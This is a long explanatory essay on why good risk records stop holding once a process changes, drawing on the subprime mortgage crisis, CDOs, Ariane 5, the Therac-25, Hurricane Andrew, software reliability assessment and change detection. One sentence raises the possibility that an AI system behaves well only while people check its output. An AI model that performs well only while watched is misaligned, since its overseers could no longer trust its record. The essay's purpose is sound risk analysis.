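Suppose 100 applicants look identical on paper, but 80 are sound borrowers with a 5% chance of default and 20 are weak ones with a 40% chance. The lender can tell them apart by interviewing them, at $1,000 each, or $100,000 in total. If it keeps all its loans, refusing the weak applicants saves it $10,000 each on average, or $200,000. If it sells 35% of its loans, at a price that doesn't depend on the interviews, it saves only $130,000, which is still more than the interviews cost. If it sells 70%, it saves $60,000 and has no reason to interview anyone. In Rajan and colleagues'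 data, lenders sold about 35% of subprime loans on average in 1997–2000 and about 70% afterwards.

When the lender interviews applicants, 5% of its borrowers default. If it stops interviewing them, weak applicants get loans too and the default rate rises to 12%, even though the average credit score and loan-to-value ratio stay the same. A model fitted to the earlier loans would still predict 5%.

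This can happen without deception. In Rajan and colleagues' theoretical model, investors know that lenders have stopped checking and pay less for the loans. A lender would like to promise to keep checking in return for a better price, but investors could not tell whether it had kept the promise.

The economist Robert Lucas made the general point in 1976, in a criticism of the statistical models that governments used to predict the effects of their policies. The relations in such models come from people's behaviour. When a new policy changes people's incentives, they behave differently, and a relation that held for decades can fail. This argument, known as the Lucas critique, applies well outside economics. A shop with a guard at the door has few thefts, but if the owner concludes that theft is rare and dismisses the guard, thefts will soon increase. Similarly, an AI system's good record could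 depend on people checking its output, and the record would stop being a guide if they checked less.

### Subprime loans, 1997–2006

To test their explanation, Rajan and colleagues used a database with over 90% of the subprime loans that lenders had sold to investors. The figures below are from their 2009 draft. The published version, *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), reaches the same conclusions and also finds that a loan's interest rate became a worse predictor of default as lenders sold more loans. This fits their explanation, because when loan officers still used soft information, a high rate for someone with a good score could mean that the officer had noticed a problem, but later the rate mostly reflected the information already in the file.

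If lenders use soft information, people with the same credit score and loan-to-value ratio will often pay different interest rates. The score and ratio together explained only about 3% of the variation in rates among loans made in 1997, but almost 50% by 2006, with most of the rise coming after 2000. The spread of rates among people with the same score also narrowed, by about 6.8% a year for scores below 600 and 2.5% a year for higher scores.

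Lenders who had learned to trust credit scores would also have produced some of this pattern, even if they had kept checking borrowers. Rajan and colleagues reply that better scores should not have made default predictions worse. They also consider whether cheaper funding led lenders to accept riskier borrowers. If it had, the spread of interest rates at a given score should have widened, because lenders would have charged the riskier borrowers more.

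In the main test, a default model (a logistic regression) fitted to loans made in 1997–2000 was used to predict defaults within two years on later loans. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9% defaulted, 7.8 percentage points more than the model predicted. The gap grew to 14.7 points for 2005 loans and 25.5 points for 2006 loans. It was largest among borrowers with low credit scores and high loan-to-value ratios, for whom soft information should have mattered most. From 2003, it was also larger for borrowers who had documented little about their income or assets than for those with full documentation.

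Any model may do worse on new loans than on the ones it was fitted to, so the researchers ran a placebo test within the early period, when lenders' incentives had changed little. They used only earlier loans to predict defaults among the low-documentation loans of 1999 and 2000, and the average error was close to zero. For fully documented loans, the error was about zero in 1999 and 1.8 points in 2000, still much smaller than the later errors.

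The placebo test covers only two years, both in an economic boom. It is good evidence that something changed after 2000, but weaker evidence of the cause. The errors for loans made in 2001 and 2002 did not differ significantly between borrowers with and without full documentation, so the 2001 recession explains those errors at least as well as a loss of soft information does.

House prices are the obvious alternative explanation for the underprediction on later loans. To allow for them, Rajan and colleagues refitted the model each year with all the loans made up to then, and added the actual change in house prices in the borrower's state over the two years after the loan, which no forecaster could have known in advance. The table shows by how many percentage points, on average, each version underpredicted defaults.

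| Loans made in | Model fitted to 1997–2000 | Model refitted each year | Refitted, with future house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

The last column is 59% of the one before it for 2005 and 40% for 2006, so about half of the refitted model's error remains. That half probably overstates the effect of lost soft information. Prices had mostly risen in the years used for fitting, so the model's estimate of the effect of a fall was based on differences between larger and smaller rises, but defaults may climb much more steeply once a house is worth less than the loan. Statewide averages also understate the falls in the towns where prices fell most.

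The loans made in 2001–2004 avoid most of this difficulty. Two years after lenders made these loans, national house prices were still higher than at the time of lending. But the model underpredicted defaults in every year, and adding house prices to the model hardly changed the errors.

### Other evidence on selling loans

Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012) object in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* that selling loans was not new. Mortgage companies, which make loans in order to sell them, had about 20% of the American market in the 1970s and nearly 60% by 1995. Loans with few documents were not new either. By 1990 they made up 30% to 35% of the mortgages insured by Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company.

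These facts count against the idea that securitisation was a sudden innovation, but they describe the whole mortgage market. In subprime lending, the share of loans sold nearly tripled in nine years, and soft information matters more for subprime borrowers than for those with steady jobs and clean credit histories.

Comparisons of sold and unsold loans give mixed results. Elul (2015), in *Securitization and Mortgage Default*, found that prime mortgages did worse if lenders had sold them to private investors. Among prime loans with adjustable rates, those sold this way fell behind on payments at a 30% higher rate than similar loans that lenders had not securitised. For subprime loans, however, his baseline estimates showed fewer defaults among the sold ones. This is limited evidence against Rajan and colleagues, because in their theory a lender doesn't know in advance which loans it will keep,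 so when it stops checking, the loans it keeps get worse too. Loans that went bad within a few months may also have stayed with the lender because nobody would buy them.

In a later study, *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* (2020), Kiefer and Mayock fitted default models to mortgages of all kinds made between 2004 and 2016. They used logistic regression and the random forest, a machine-learning method that combines the predictions of many decision trees. Both could be very inaccurate for loans made in other years, even those made after 2008, when private securitisation had almost disappeared.

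Kiefer and Mayock attribute the problem to events after a loan begins. A borrower with a given credit score and loan-to-value ratio is more likely to default if house prices then fall or household finances worsen, and the link between the recorded facts and those later events differs from one year's loans to the next. A default model can therefore fail even if lenders check applicants the same way as before. This makes the failure of models after 2000 weak support on its own for Rajan and colleagues. They must rely on more specific evidence, namely the narrowing of interest rates and the larger errors among borrowers with low scores and few documents.

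### A "meltdown" with a 5% probability

According to the rival account, the analysts knew how badly subprime loans would do if house prices fell, and thought a fall unlikely. Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2008), in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, set it out with a simple formula. If f is foreclosures, p is house prices and t is time, then

df/dt = df/dp × dp/dt.

The growth in foreclosures equals the sensitivity of foreclosures to house prices multiplied by the change in those prices. A forecaster could have been wrong about either factor.

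The clearest evidence is an August 2005 report by analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers. They estimated the losses on a pool of new subprime loans under five house-price scenarios and gave each scenario a probability. The table combines the three favourable scenarios.

| Annual change in house prices | Probability | Predicted loss on the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Rise of 5% to 11% | 80% | 1% to 6% |
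| None ("pessimistic") | 15% | 11.1% |
| Fall of 5% in the near term ("meltdown") | 5% | 17.1% |

By 2012 the forecast loss on comparable loans was about 22%, after house prices had fallen further than the "meltdown" scenario assumed. Foote and colleagues conclude that the analysts were about right on how sensitive losses were to house prices. With Lehman's probabilities, the average loss across the scenarios was between 3% and 7%. With the same model of borrower behavior, it would have been 10% to 12% if the analysts had given the meltdown a 50% chance and reduced the other probabilities in proportion.

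The probabilities Lehman gave its scenarios were hard to justify from the long record. American house prices had risen by less than 1% a year after inflation between 1890 and 2004. In Lehman's central scenario, which had a probability of 50%, they rose by 5% a year before inflation, and in the two more optimistic scenarios they rose by at least 8%. Recent years had too much influence on the probabilities, as the calm decade had on the banks' market-risk models.

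John Paulson, a hedge fund manager with no background in mortgages, used the longer record of house prices. They had grown by 1.4% a year after inflation from 1975 to 2000 and by over 7% a year for the next five. He concluded that prices would have to fall by almost 40% to return to their trend, though those growth rates alone imply a fall of about 24%. He bet against subprime securities and made $15 billion.

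Foote and colleagues point out that six of the ten institutions with the largest losses by June 2008 owned companies that made subprime loans. Executives at Bear Stearns, a bank involved at every stage from lending to securitisation, had invested heavily in two of its funds that held subprime securities. People who thought they were selling bad loans to unsuspecting buyers would hardly have kept so many. This is a strong argument against deliberate fraud, but it doesn't rule out careless lending, since a lender can neglect to check its borrowers and still believe that rising house prices will cover the losses.

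Gerardi and colleagues tested whether a statistician in 2005 could have estimated the effect of falling house prices, using data that ended in 2004. The usual industry database had little on loans from before 1999 and so almost no experience of falling prices. They therefore also used records of Massachusetts homeowners since the late 1980s, which included a period of falling prices. With either dataset, a forecaster who knew the later path of prices would have expected a large rise in foreclosures from 2007, though the industry data gave a smaller rise than occurred.

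Part of the difference comes from what each database counts. Suppose a woman buys a house, refinances three times as its price rises, and then defaults. A database of loans shows three successes and one default, while a database of owners shows one owner and one foreclosure. While prices rose, struggling borrowers could often refinance instead of defaulting, and each new loan paid off the old one, adding a success to the lenders' track record. These successes depended on rising prices, so they were poor evidence of what would happen when prices fell.

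Two other popular explanations, jumps in loan payments and new types of loan, have much less support. Many subprime loans had a low "teaser" interest rate for two years, after which payments jumped. Most defaults on these loans came long before the first jump, according to work by Christopher Mayer, Karen Pence and Shane Sherlund that Gerardi and colleagues cite. Foote and colleagues found that 84% of the borrowers who lost their homes in 2007–2010 first fell behind when their payment was the same as at the start. New types of loan also explain little. Regulators approved the "option" mortgage, which lets people pay less than the interest they owe, for widespread use as early as 1981.

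### How pooling magnified the errors

Subprime losses spread through the financial system partly because banks had built securities that multiplied any error in the estimated default rate. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) begins with two bonds that each pay $1 but have a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing. A bank pools them and sells two $1 claims on the pool. The junior claim takes the first loss, so it fails if either bond defaults, while the senior claim fails only if both do.

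If the defaults are independent, the senior claim has a 10% × 10% = 1% chance of failing. If the bonds always default together, it has a 10% chance and is no safer than a single bond. If each bond defaults with probability p and the defaults have correlation ρ, the chance is p² + ρp(1−p). A correlation of only 0.2 raises the chance of failure from 1% to 2.8%.

An error in the default rate grows in a similar way. If defaults are independent and the true rate is 20% instead of the expected 10%, each bond is twice as risky, but the senior claim is four times as risky (a 4% chance of failing instead of 1%). With three bonds, a claim that fails only if all three default is eight times as risky.

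Banks then pooled the riskier claims again. The junior claim on the two bonds has a 19% chance of failing. A bank could combine it with an identical claim on a separate pair of bonds and issue a new senior claim that fails only if both junior claims do. If the two pairs are independent, the new claim has a 3.6% chance of failing. If the junior claims always fail together, the chance is 19%, the same as for either junior claim.

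Securities of this kind are called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds, where each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years. The default correlation was 0.2 within a pool, and defaults in different pools were independent. The senior claim on each pool took only losses above 12% of the pool's value, and the middle claim took losses between 6% and 12%. They then pooled the 40 middle claims and divided this new pool in the same way. The table shows how changes in the assumptions affected the credit ratings, which run from AAA (safest) down through BBB and B to C, with plus and minus signs omitted.

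| Claim | Original assumptions | Default rate 7.5% | Default rate 10% | Correlation 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior claim on a bond pool | AAA | AAA | A | A |
| Middle claim on a bond pool | BBB | B | CCC | BB |
| Middle claim on the re-pooled claims | AAA | BBB | too risky to rate | B |

When the default rate doubled to 10%, the senior claim on a bond pool lost 0.01% of its expected payment, while the middle claim on the re-pooled securities, which also began with an AAA rating, lost half.

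Real securities followed the same pattern. Foote and colleagues report that investors lost money on fewer than 10% of the AAA-rated securities that banks built directly from mortgages in 2006, even though lenders eventually foreclosed on 70% of the subprime loans in some pools. But about 90% of the AAA-rated CDOs built from the riskier claims on such securities suffered losses.

Different analysts had assessed the two kinds of security. Mortgage analysts worked from individual loans, so they could estimate how each borrower would be affected if house prices fell by 10%, and they could see that borrowers all over the country would default at the same time. CDO analysts worked from past market data, such as the price of insurance against default on the BBB-rated claims that went into a CDO. The correlations in those data were low because house prices had not fallen nationwide during the period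 covered, and the analysts assumed that the correlations would stay low.

Mortgage analysts at the Swiss bank UBS published reports showing that even a small fall in house prices would wipe out BBB-rated subprime securities. Meanwhile, UBS was creating CDOs from such securities and investing in them. Foote and colleagues think the incentives within such firms may explain why nobody connected the two.

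### How much had lending changed?

The errors for loans made in 2006 give a rough estimate of how much changed lending contributed. The model fitted to 1997–2000 data was wrong by 25.5 percentage points. Refitting it with loans made up to 2005 removed 10.4 points, and adding future house prices removed another 9, leaving 6.1. If changed lending explains only those 6.1 points, it accounts for about a quarter of the error. But the newer loans already reflected lenders' new habits, so changed lending may also explain the part removed by refitting, which would raise its share to nearly two-thirds. That is an upper limit, because refitting will also have picked up other changes.

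Gerardi and colleagues would put the figure lower. They accept that lending had become riskier, but find the recorded change much too small to explain the defaults. The average loan made in 2006 defaulted more often than the riskiest category of loans made in 2004. This is a good argument against blaming the recorded mix of borrowers, but it doesn't count against Rajan and colleagues' explanation that borrowers with the same recorded facts had become worse. Gerardi and colleagues concede that an unobserved decline in lending standards could explain why their own models often predicted too few defaults. A mistake about the effect of falling house prices could also explain it, and no research had separated the two explanations when they wrote.

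Each explanation probably holds for different loans. House prices cannot easily explain the errors on loans made in 2003 and 2004, but they were probably the larger cause of the errors on loans made in 2006. They were decisive for CDOs, because only a nationwide fall in prices could make so many separate pools fail together.

The fall in house prices may have been part of a changed process. Gerardi and colleagues take no position on why prices rose and fell. If easier credit pushed prices up, lenders helped create the danger their models left out. Foreclosures then put more houses on the market, which could lower prices and cause more foreclosures, another case of endogenous risk. Foote and colleagues think instead that a belief in rising prices came before the easier credit and led lenders and investors to accept borrowers they would otherwise have refused.

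The two explanations also call for different data. A longer record would have helped with house prices, as the Massachusetts data showed. Kiefer and Mayock also found that logistic models became more stable when fitted to loans from a mixture of good and bad years, though the random forest hardly improved. But when lenders change how they choose borrowers, Rajan and colleagues warn that a longer record is likely to make the estimate worse, because it adds loans from when lenders still checked borrowers. An analyst in 2005 therefore needed old data on house prices and recent data on lending. The rating agency Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults for loans without documents by about 60%, but only in November 2007, when the market for subprime securities was already collapsing.

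## Safety records carried over to changed systems

Engineers often have to decide how much of a product's good safety record still applies after the product or its setting changes. Mortgage analysts faced a similar decision about the records of loans made before lenders relaxed their checks. The change is usually easier to identify in engineering, because somebody designed it, but experienced organisations have still misjudged its effect on risk.

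### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 4, which first flew in 1988, carried an inertial reference system, which used its own sensors to calculate the rocket's position and movement. Engineers reused the unit's design and much of its software in the larger Ariane 5. On 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into the launch sequence of its first flight, Ariane 5 veered off course, broke up and exploded.

According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), software in the rocket's inertial reference unit converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed about five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value grew too large, and the resulting error shut the unit down. The backup unit was running the same software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. A backup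 protects against random hardware faults, but not against a design fault that both units share.

The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found that programmers had protected several other values against overflow but had left the one that depended on horizontal speed unprotected, without fully analysing how large it could become after lift-off. This did no harm on Ariane 4, which could not build up enough horizontal speed in its first 40 seconds to cause an overflow. Even a thousand more Ariane 4 flights would therefore not have revealed the fault. The probability of this failure rose from practically zero on Ariane 4's trajectory to close to one on Ariane 5's.

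A ground test could have revealed the fault. After the accident, engineers reproduced the failure by running the software with data from the lost flight. But the unit's specification had not included Ariane 5's trajectory, and the full system tests before launch used simulated outputs in place of the real units. The calculation that failed served no purpose after lift-off and kept running only because of an old Ariane 4 requirement. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* begins by recommending that the calculation be switched off at lift-off and that no software run in flight unless it is needed.

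### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that treated patients with electrons or X-rays. Its predecessor, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks, which physically stopped the beam unless the machine's parts were in a safe position. The designers of the Therac-25 left these out and relied on the computer for safety. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six people massive overdoses, and some of them died.

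In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed an accident at a clinic in Tyler, Texas. To make X-rays, the Therac-25 fired a very strong electron beam at a metal target in front of the patient. An operator typed the code for X-rays by mistake and corrected it to electrons within a few seconds. The software registered only part of the correction, so the machine fired the strong beam with no target in the way. By then, the clinic had treated more than 500 patients on the machine without such an accident. By the rule of three, that record was consistent with a risk of up to 0.6% per patient.

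According to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, the Therac-20 had the same software fault, but its interlocks limited the consequences. A physicist in Chicago later found that when new students used a Therac-20, their unusual typing set off the fault and tripped fuses and circuit breakers as often as three times a week. The machine shut down and nobody was hurt, so these faults did not appear in a count of injuries.

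Suppose a software fault occurs in one treatment in 1,000 and the interlocks miss one fault in 1,000. The machine will then injure one patient in a million, and it has a 90% chance of treating 100,000 patients without injuring anyone. If a designer keeps the software but removes the interlocks, the next 100,000 treatments will injure about 100 people. The earlier record is accurate, but only for the software combined with the interlocks.

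The manufacturer left software errors out of its 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25, reasoning that extensive testing had reduced them. Leveson and Turner also found that the analysis put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justification. In her thirty-year retrospective, *The Therac-25*, Leveson observes that software often controls the hardware backups that engineers still use.

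### Hurricane Andrew

Hurricane Andrew struck Florida south of Miami on 24 August 1992. It caused $26 billion of damage and led to 790,000 insurance claims, which cost insurers $15.5 billion, more than any earlier catastrophe in the United States (PropertyCasualty360, 2007). Many insurers had based their prices mainly on past losses. An official at a claims-data firm recalled that one company was suddenly "paying out more money than they had made the previous 20 years" (PropertyCasualty360, 2012).

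Counts of the insolvent insurers differ. An early count by the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, was eight, plus several subsidiaries that could pay claims only with money from a parent company. Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026) gives at least 11 from official sources and at least 16 from the institute, whose count now includes failures in 1993. The insolvent companies left nearly 25,000 unpaid claims worth $500 million.

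The amount of property that hurricanes could destroy had grown, although the hurricanes themselves had not changed much. According to the census, the population of Dade County, which includes Miami, grew from about 495,000 in 1950 to 1.94 million in 1990. An insurer's average yearly loss is the number of storms per year, multiplied by the value of the insured property in their path and by the share of it they destroy. If a severe storm comes once in 30 years and destroys 5% of the property, the average loss is about $17 million a year on $10 billion of property, and about $67 million a year if building raises the total to $40 billion. A 25-year record also has a 43% chance of containing no such storm. Florida's insurers therefore had too few storms on record as well as a changed process.

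Reinsurers, which insure other insurers, also knew little about where their risks were. Before Hurricane Andrew, they usually saw only the total value covered in each state, a broker told Business Insurance in *Deadly windstorm Hurricane Andrew* (2022). Two insurers could each cover 20,000 Florida houses worth $100,000 apiece, one with 2% of its houses in Dade County and the other with half. If a storm destroyed a tenth of each insurer's houses in that county, the first would lose $4 million and the second $100 million, although their state totals were identical.

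After Hurricane Andrew, reinsurers and then ordinary insurers adopted catastrophe models, which a few firms had recently developed. These models simulate thousands of years of storms, using historical data on how often hurricanes form, how strong they get and where they go. They estimate the wind at each insured building and the damage it would do, then add up the losses for each simulated year. In 10,000 simulated years, the hundredth-largest annual loss is the level that losses should reach or exceed about once a century. Unlike historical simulation of value at risk, catastrophe models can include events that nobody has recorded.

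Karen Clark, who had built one of the first such models, argued that Andrew should not have surprised anyone. In *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers* (Clark, 1992), published three months after the storm, she objected to people treating it as a freak and wrote that it was far from the "Big One". However, a model developer said in Claims Journal's *Can the Florida Insurance Market Withstand a $100B Repeat of Hurricane Andrew?* that the hurricanes of 2004 and 2005 had exposed two gaps in the models. Insurers had undervalued the buildings they covered, and the models had to allow for economic, social and political effects that add to losses after a disaster.

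### Evidence from failure-free operation

Catastrophe models work because storms and buildings can be studied separately. Software is harder to divide this way, so engineers often rely on how long a program has run without failing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out how much confidence such a record can give.

They assume that a program fails at a constant but unknown rate of λ per hour, so that its chance of running for t hours without failure is e^(−λt). Someone who knows almost nothing might treat every value of λ as equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, Bayes' rule gives λ the probability density t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging e^(−λt) over this density gives the chance of a further t hours without failure:

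t₀ / (t₀ + t).

Someone who knows almost nothing about a program's failure rate, except that it has run for some time without failing, should give it an even chance of running for that long again without failing. After 1,000 failure-free hours, it has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only a 9% chance of running for another 10,000. Under American aviation guidance, there should be fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. To give the program an even chance of running for a billion more hours, that person would first need to see a billion failure-free hours, which is about 114,000 years.

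Littlewood and Strigini concede that this starting point is unrealistic, but starting with more confidence does not make the test more informative. Their engineer needs a 50% chance that a program will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000 hours. In one of their examples, the engineer must already put that chance at 46% before the test, and passing the test raises it to 50%.

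That initial confidence could come from a company's earlier products. If ten out of ten have met the required standard, Laplace's rule of succession still gives the next one a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. The estimate assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted way to measure the similarity of two programs. Improving a trusted program in small steps is sensible, but any repair can introduce a new fault, and the only direct evidence that it hasn't is another long period without failure.

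### Replacing a system with one thought to be better

Engineers who replace a system usually believe the new one is better, as AI developers do with each new model. IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic systems, accepts an operating record as evidence only if it comes from an identical system under identical conditions. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) consider this rule too strict, because small changes rarely make a system much less reliable.

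In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) examined what an assessor must believe about the replacement before the old system's record counts as evidence about it. They consider systems that act only when needed, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown, and call each such occasion a demand. Suppose the old system is known to fail on one demand in 1,000, and the assessor is 90% confident that the new one is no worse. The other 10% covers every way the new system could be worse, including failing on every demand. In the worst case, the new system's probability of failure on a demand is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1, or about 10%, a hundred times the old rate.

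Successful tests of the new system soon rule out such extremes. The table gives the new system's expected failures per million demands after a given number of tests without failure. The assessor has only a rough idea of the old system's reliability and expects it to fail once in 1,000 demands on average. The second column is calculated as if the new system were the old one, and the other two give the worst case that fits the assessor's beliefs.

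| Tests passed | Old estimate reused | Worst case, if certain the new system is no worse | Worst case, if 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 473 | 500 | 645 |
| 10,000 | 83 | 138 | 237 |
| 100,000 | 9 | 26 | 114 |

Reusing the old estimate can be too optimistic even if an assessor is certain that the replacement is no worse. Suppose the designers removed only the most serious faults, turning what would have been a very unreliable system into a mediocre one. A very unreliable system would soon fail a test, but a mediocre one can pass thousands, so passing them is weaker evidence that the replacement is excellent. If the assessor is only 90% confident that the replacement is no worse, the worst case never falls below 86 failures per million, however many tests the new system passes, because it may be worse in exactly those cases where the old one was best. An assessor can use these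 limits, which are not best guesses, to see how much a more favourable estimate depends on confidence in the replacement.

More evidence from before a change can reduce confidence in what happens after it. Salako and colleagues imagine a company that has tested a driverless car in one city and wants to use it in another. The company is 90% sure that the car will cause no more than one fatal accident in 10 billion miles. It wants 95% confidence that the rate in the second city is below one in 100 million miles, roughly the rate for human drivers in America. If it ignored the first city, it would need about 75 million miles in the second without a fatal accident. A record from the first city can reduce this number, sometimes to zero, but beyond some point more safe miles in the first city increase it again without limit.

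Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) explain why in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*. The company has said only that the second city is probably no more dangerous than the first, so the car could still be extremely safe in the first city and slightly too dangerous in the second. Every safe mile in the first city fits that possibility well, so after enough of them it largely determines the worst case.

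The problem disappears if the company can justify the stronger belief that the change had probability φ of doing no harm, however safe the car was before. The lowest justifiable confidence in the new situation then approaches φ as the old record grows. If φ is 95%, even an endless record from the first city guarantees only 95% confidence on the first day in the second. With the same targets, another 100 million miles in the second city without a fatal accident would raise this to 98%.

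Adding a safety device is a good reason to believe that a changed system is at least as safe as the old one. If engineers keep a reactor's protection system and add an independent monitor that can also shut the reactor down, the new arrangement should fail only on demands where the old one would have failed too, apart from a small chance that the monitor itself introduces a fault. The designers of the Therac-25 instead removed a safeguard. Other things being equal, the old machine's accident rate was therefore a lower limit on the new one's risk.

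The same mathematics applies when the surroundings change but the system doesn't. Littlewood and colleagues mention Ariane 5, whose engineers wrongly believed that the new conditions were no more demanding than the old ones. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) extends the approach to driverless cars whose software or surroundings change. According to the paper, reusing old evidence blindly can lead to overconfidence, while rejecting all of it wastes information and makes testing more expensive.

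### Commercial aviation

Changes in commercial aviation have mostly made flying safer, so old accident rates now overstate the danger. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 how often airline passengers around the world had died in accidents or attacks. The rate was one death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977, one per 2.7 million in 1998–2007 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The earliest rate would have overestimated the risk in 2018–2022 by a factor of 39, and the 1998–2007 rate by a factor of five.

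A longer record would have made this error worse, because airlines had meanwhile gained more reliable engines, better simulator training, and devices that warn pilots when they are flying towards the ground or another aircraft. Like the monitor added to a reactor, such a device provides another chance to avoid an accident and leaves the older safeguards in place.

Investigators also study crashes in detail, and regulators and manufacturers often remove the causes they find. The historical accident rate therefore includes crashes whose causes have since been removed. But the improvement depends on people continuing this work, so the latest rate is no more permanent than the earlier ones.

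A change can make flying more dangerous even while the average accident rate is falling. Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017 as a new version of an airliner with a long and good safety record. Its new control software could repeatedly push the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The record of the earlier 737s had understated the risk of flying on the MAX, although past accident rates still overstated the risk of air travel as a whole.

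## Why a clean record is slow to reveal a change

Airlines flew the 737 MAX for about seventeen months before its first crash. Its accident record was clean all that time, although the fault in its control software was already there. When accidents are rare, there are long gaps between them even after the underlying process has become much more dangerous. By Bayes' rule, a clean record is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed.

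### A risk estimate that allows for a change

Suppose a chemical plant has had a yearly risk of catastrophe of p₀, and its owners then alter it. With probability q, the alteration was a regime change that moved the yearly risk to p₁. Otherwise the old rate still applies. The risk for the coming year is the average of the two rates, weighted by their probabilities:

risk = (1−q)·p₀ + q·p₁.

Suppose the historical rate p₀ is 1 in 10,000, the rate under a changed process p₁ is 1 in 100, and the probability q that the process has changed is 5%. The old process then contributes 0.95 in 10,000 to the risk, and the possible new one contributes 5 in 10,000. The total is about 6 in 10,000, six times the historical rate, and 84% of it comes from the 5% chance of a change. A more accurate value of p₀ would hardly help, because the risk would still be 5 in 10,000 even if p₀ were zero.

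### Ten quiet years

A year without a catastrophe has a probability of 0.99 if the plant has become more dangerous and 0.9999 if it hasn't. By Bayes' rule, each clean year therefore multiplies the odds of a change by 0.99/0.9999, or about 0.990. Ten clean years multiply the odds by 0.905, which lowers q, the probability of a change, only from 5% to 4.5%. The effect is small because even the more dangerous plant has a 90% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe.

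| Clean years since the alteration | Probability of a change (q) | Yearly risk per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 6.0 |
| 10 | 4.5% | 5.5 |
| 50 | 3.1% | 4.1 |
| 100 | 1.9% | 2.9 |
| 236 | 0.5% | 1.5 |

A single catastrophe would multiply the odds by 100 and raise q to 84% at once, but by then the harm is done.

A clean record lowers q faster when the suspected new rate is higher, so a short one can rule out a disastrous change but not a merely serious one. Ten clean years would lower q to 1.8% if the suspected rate were 1 in 10, and to about 0.005% if it were 1 in 2.

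The table also assumes that the plant could have changed only once. If its owners keep altering it, each clean year slightly reduces suspicion about past alterations, but new alterations add more. With these rates, a 1 in 2,000 chance of a harmful change each year is enough to keep q at 5% indefinitely.

### How much evidence each observation carries

Engineers who design alarms for factories and computer networks have a general theory of how long it takes to detect a change. For each observation, they calculate how many times more probable it is after a change than before one, and use the natural logarithm of this likelihood ratio as their measure of evidence. An alarm that needs little evidence will often go off when nothing has changed, so they set a threshold that the total evidence must reach. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, show that the average delay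 is roughly this threshold divided by the average evidence per observation after the change.

In one example, a series of measurements has a standard deviation of 1, and its average shifts from 0 to 0.1. Nobody could see the shift in a plot of the data. An algorithm that is optimal for this type of problem takes about 500 measurements to detect it, because each measurement provides only 0.005 units of evidence on average.

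When false alarms must be rare, the theory sets a minimum delay for a given false-alarm rate that no statistical method can beat. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies this theory to the point where a language model starts making things up. In that setting, each token (a word or part of a word) carries about 3.5 units of evidence, so the minimum delay is between one and two tokens.

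If the change has happened at the plant, a year of watching for catastrophes yields an average of 0.01·ln 100 + 0.99·ln(0.99/0.9999), or 0.036, units of evidence. Raising the odds of a change a hundredfold takes ln 100, or 4.6, units, which would take about 127 years to collect. Nearly all of that evidence would come from a catastrophe, so an earlier warning has to come from events that happen more often.

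### Precursors

A precursor is a smaller, more frequent event, such as a near miss, that shares causes with the catastrophe. Suppose the plant used to have one near miss a year on average, at random times, and would have three a year after a harmful change. If it has k near misses in t years, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a change by

3ᵏ · e^(−2t).

Each near miss triples the odds that the process has changed. The odds shrink during the gaps between near misses, because long gaps are less likely at the higher rate. After a change, the average gain is 3·ln 3 − 2, or 1.3 units of evidence a year, about 36 times the gain from watching only for catastrophes. The odds grow a hundredfold in just under four years on average, which raises q from 5% to at least 84%, as much as a catastrophe would.

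Near misses can also reassure people sooner. If they keep happening at the old rate of one a year, q falls from 5% to 0.5% in 2.6 years on average, instead of 236.

A precursor helps predict an accident only if the two share a cause. The blown fuses on the Therac-20 were good precursors of the Therac-25's overdoses because the same software fault caused both. Ariane 4's flights, by contrast, could not have produced a precursor of Ariane 5's overflow.

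Uncertainty about what causes near-miss reports to rise or stay steady limits how far their count can move q. Suppose there is a 10% chance that near-miss reports will triple for an unrelated reason, such as a new reporting system. A tripling is then at most ten times as likely after a harmful change as without one, so it cannot raise q above 34%, however long it lasts. If there is also a 20% chance that a harmful change would leave the near-miss rate unchanged, a steady count cannot lower q below about 1%.

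### How low a risk estimate can go

A frequency-based estimate is an argument with a premise, that the process has stayed the same, and q is the probability that this premise is false. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use an equation of the same form for any scientific risk estimate. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument behind the estimate is sound, then

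P(X) = P(X|A)·P(A) + P(X|not A)·P(not A).

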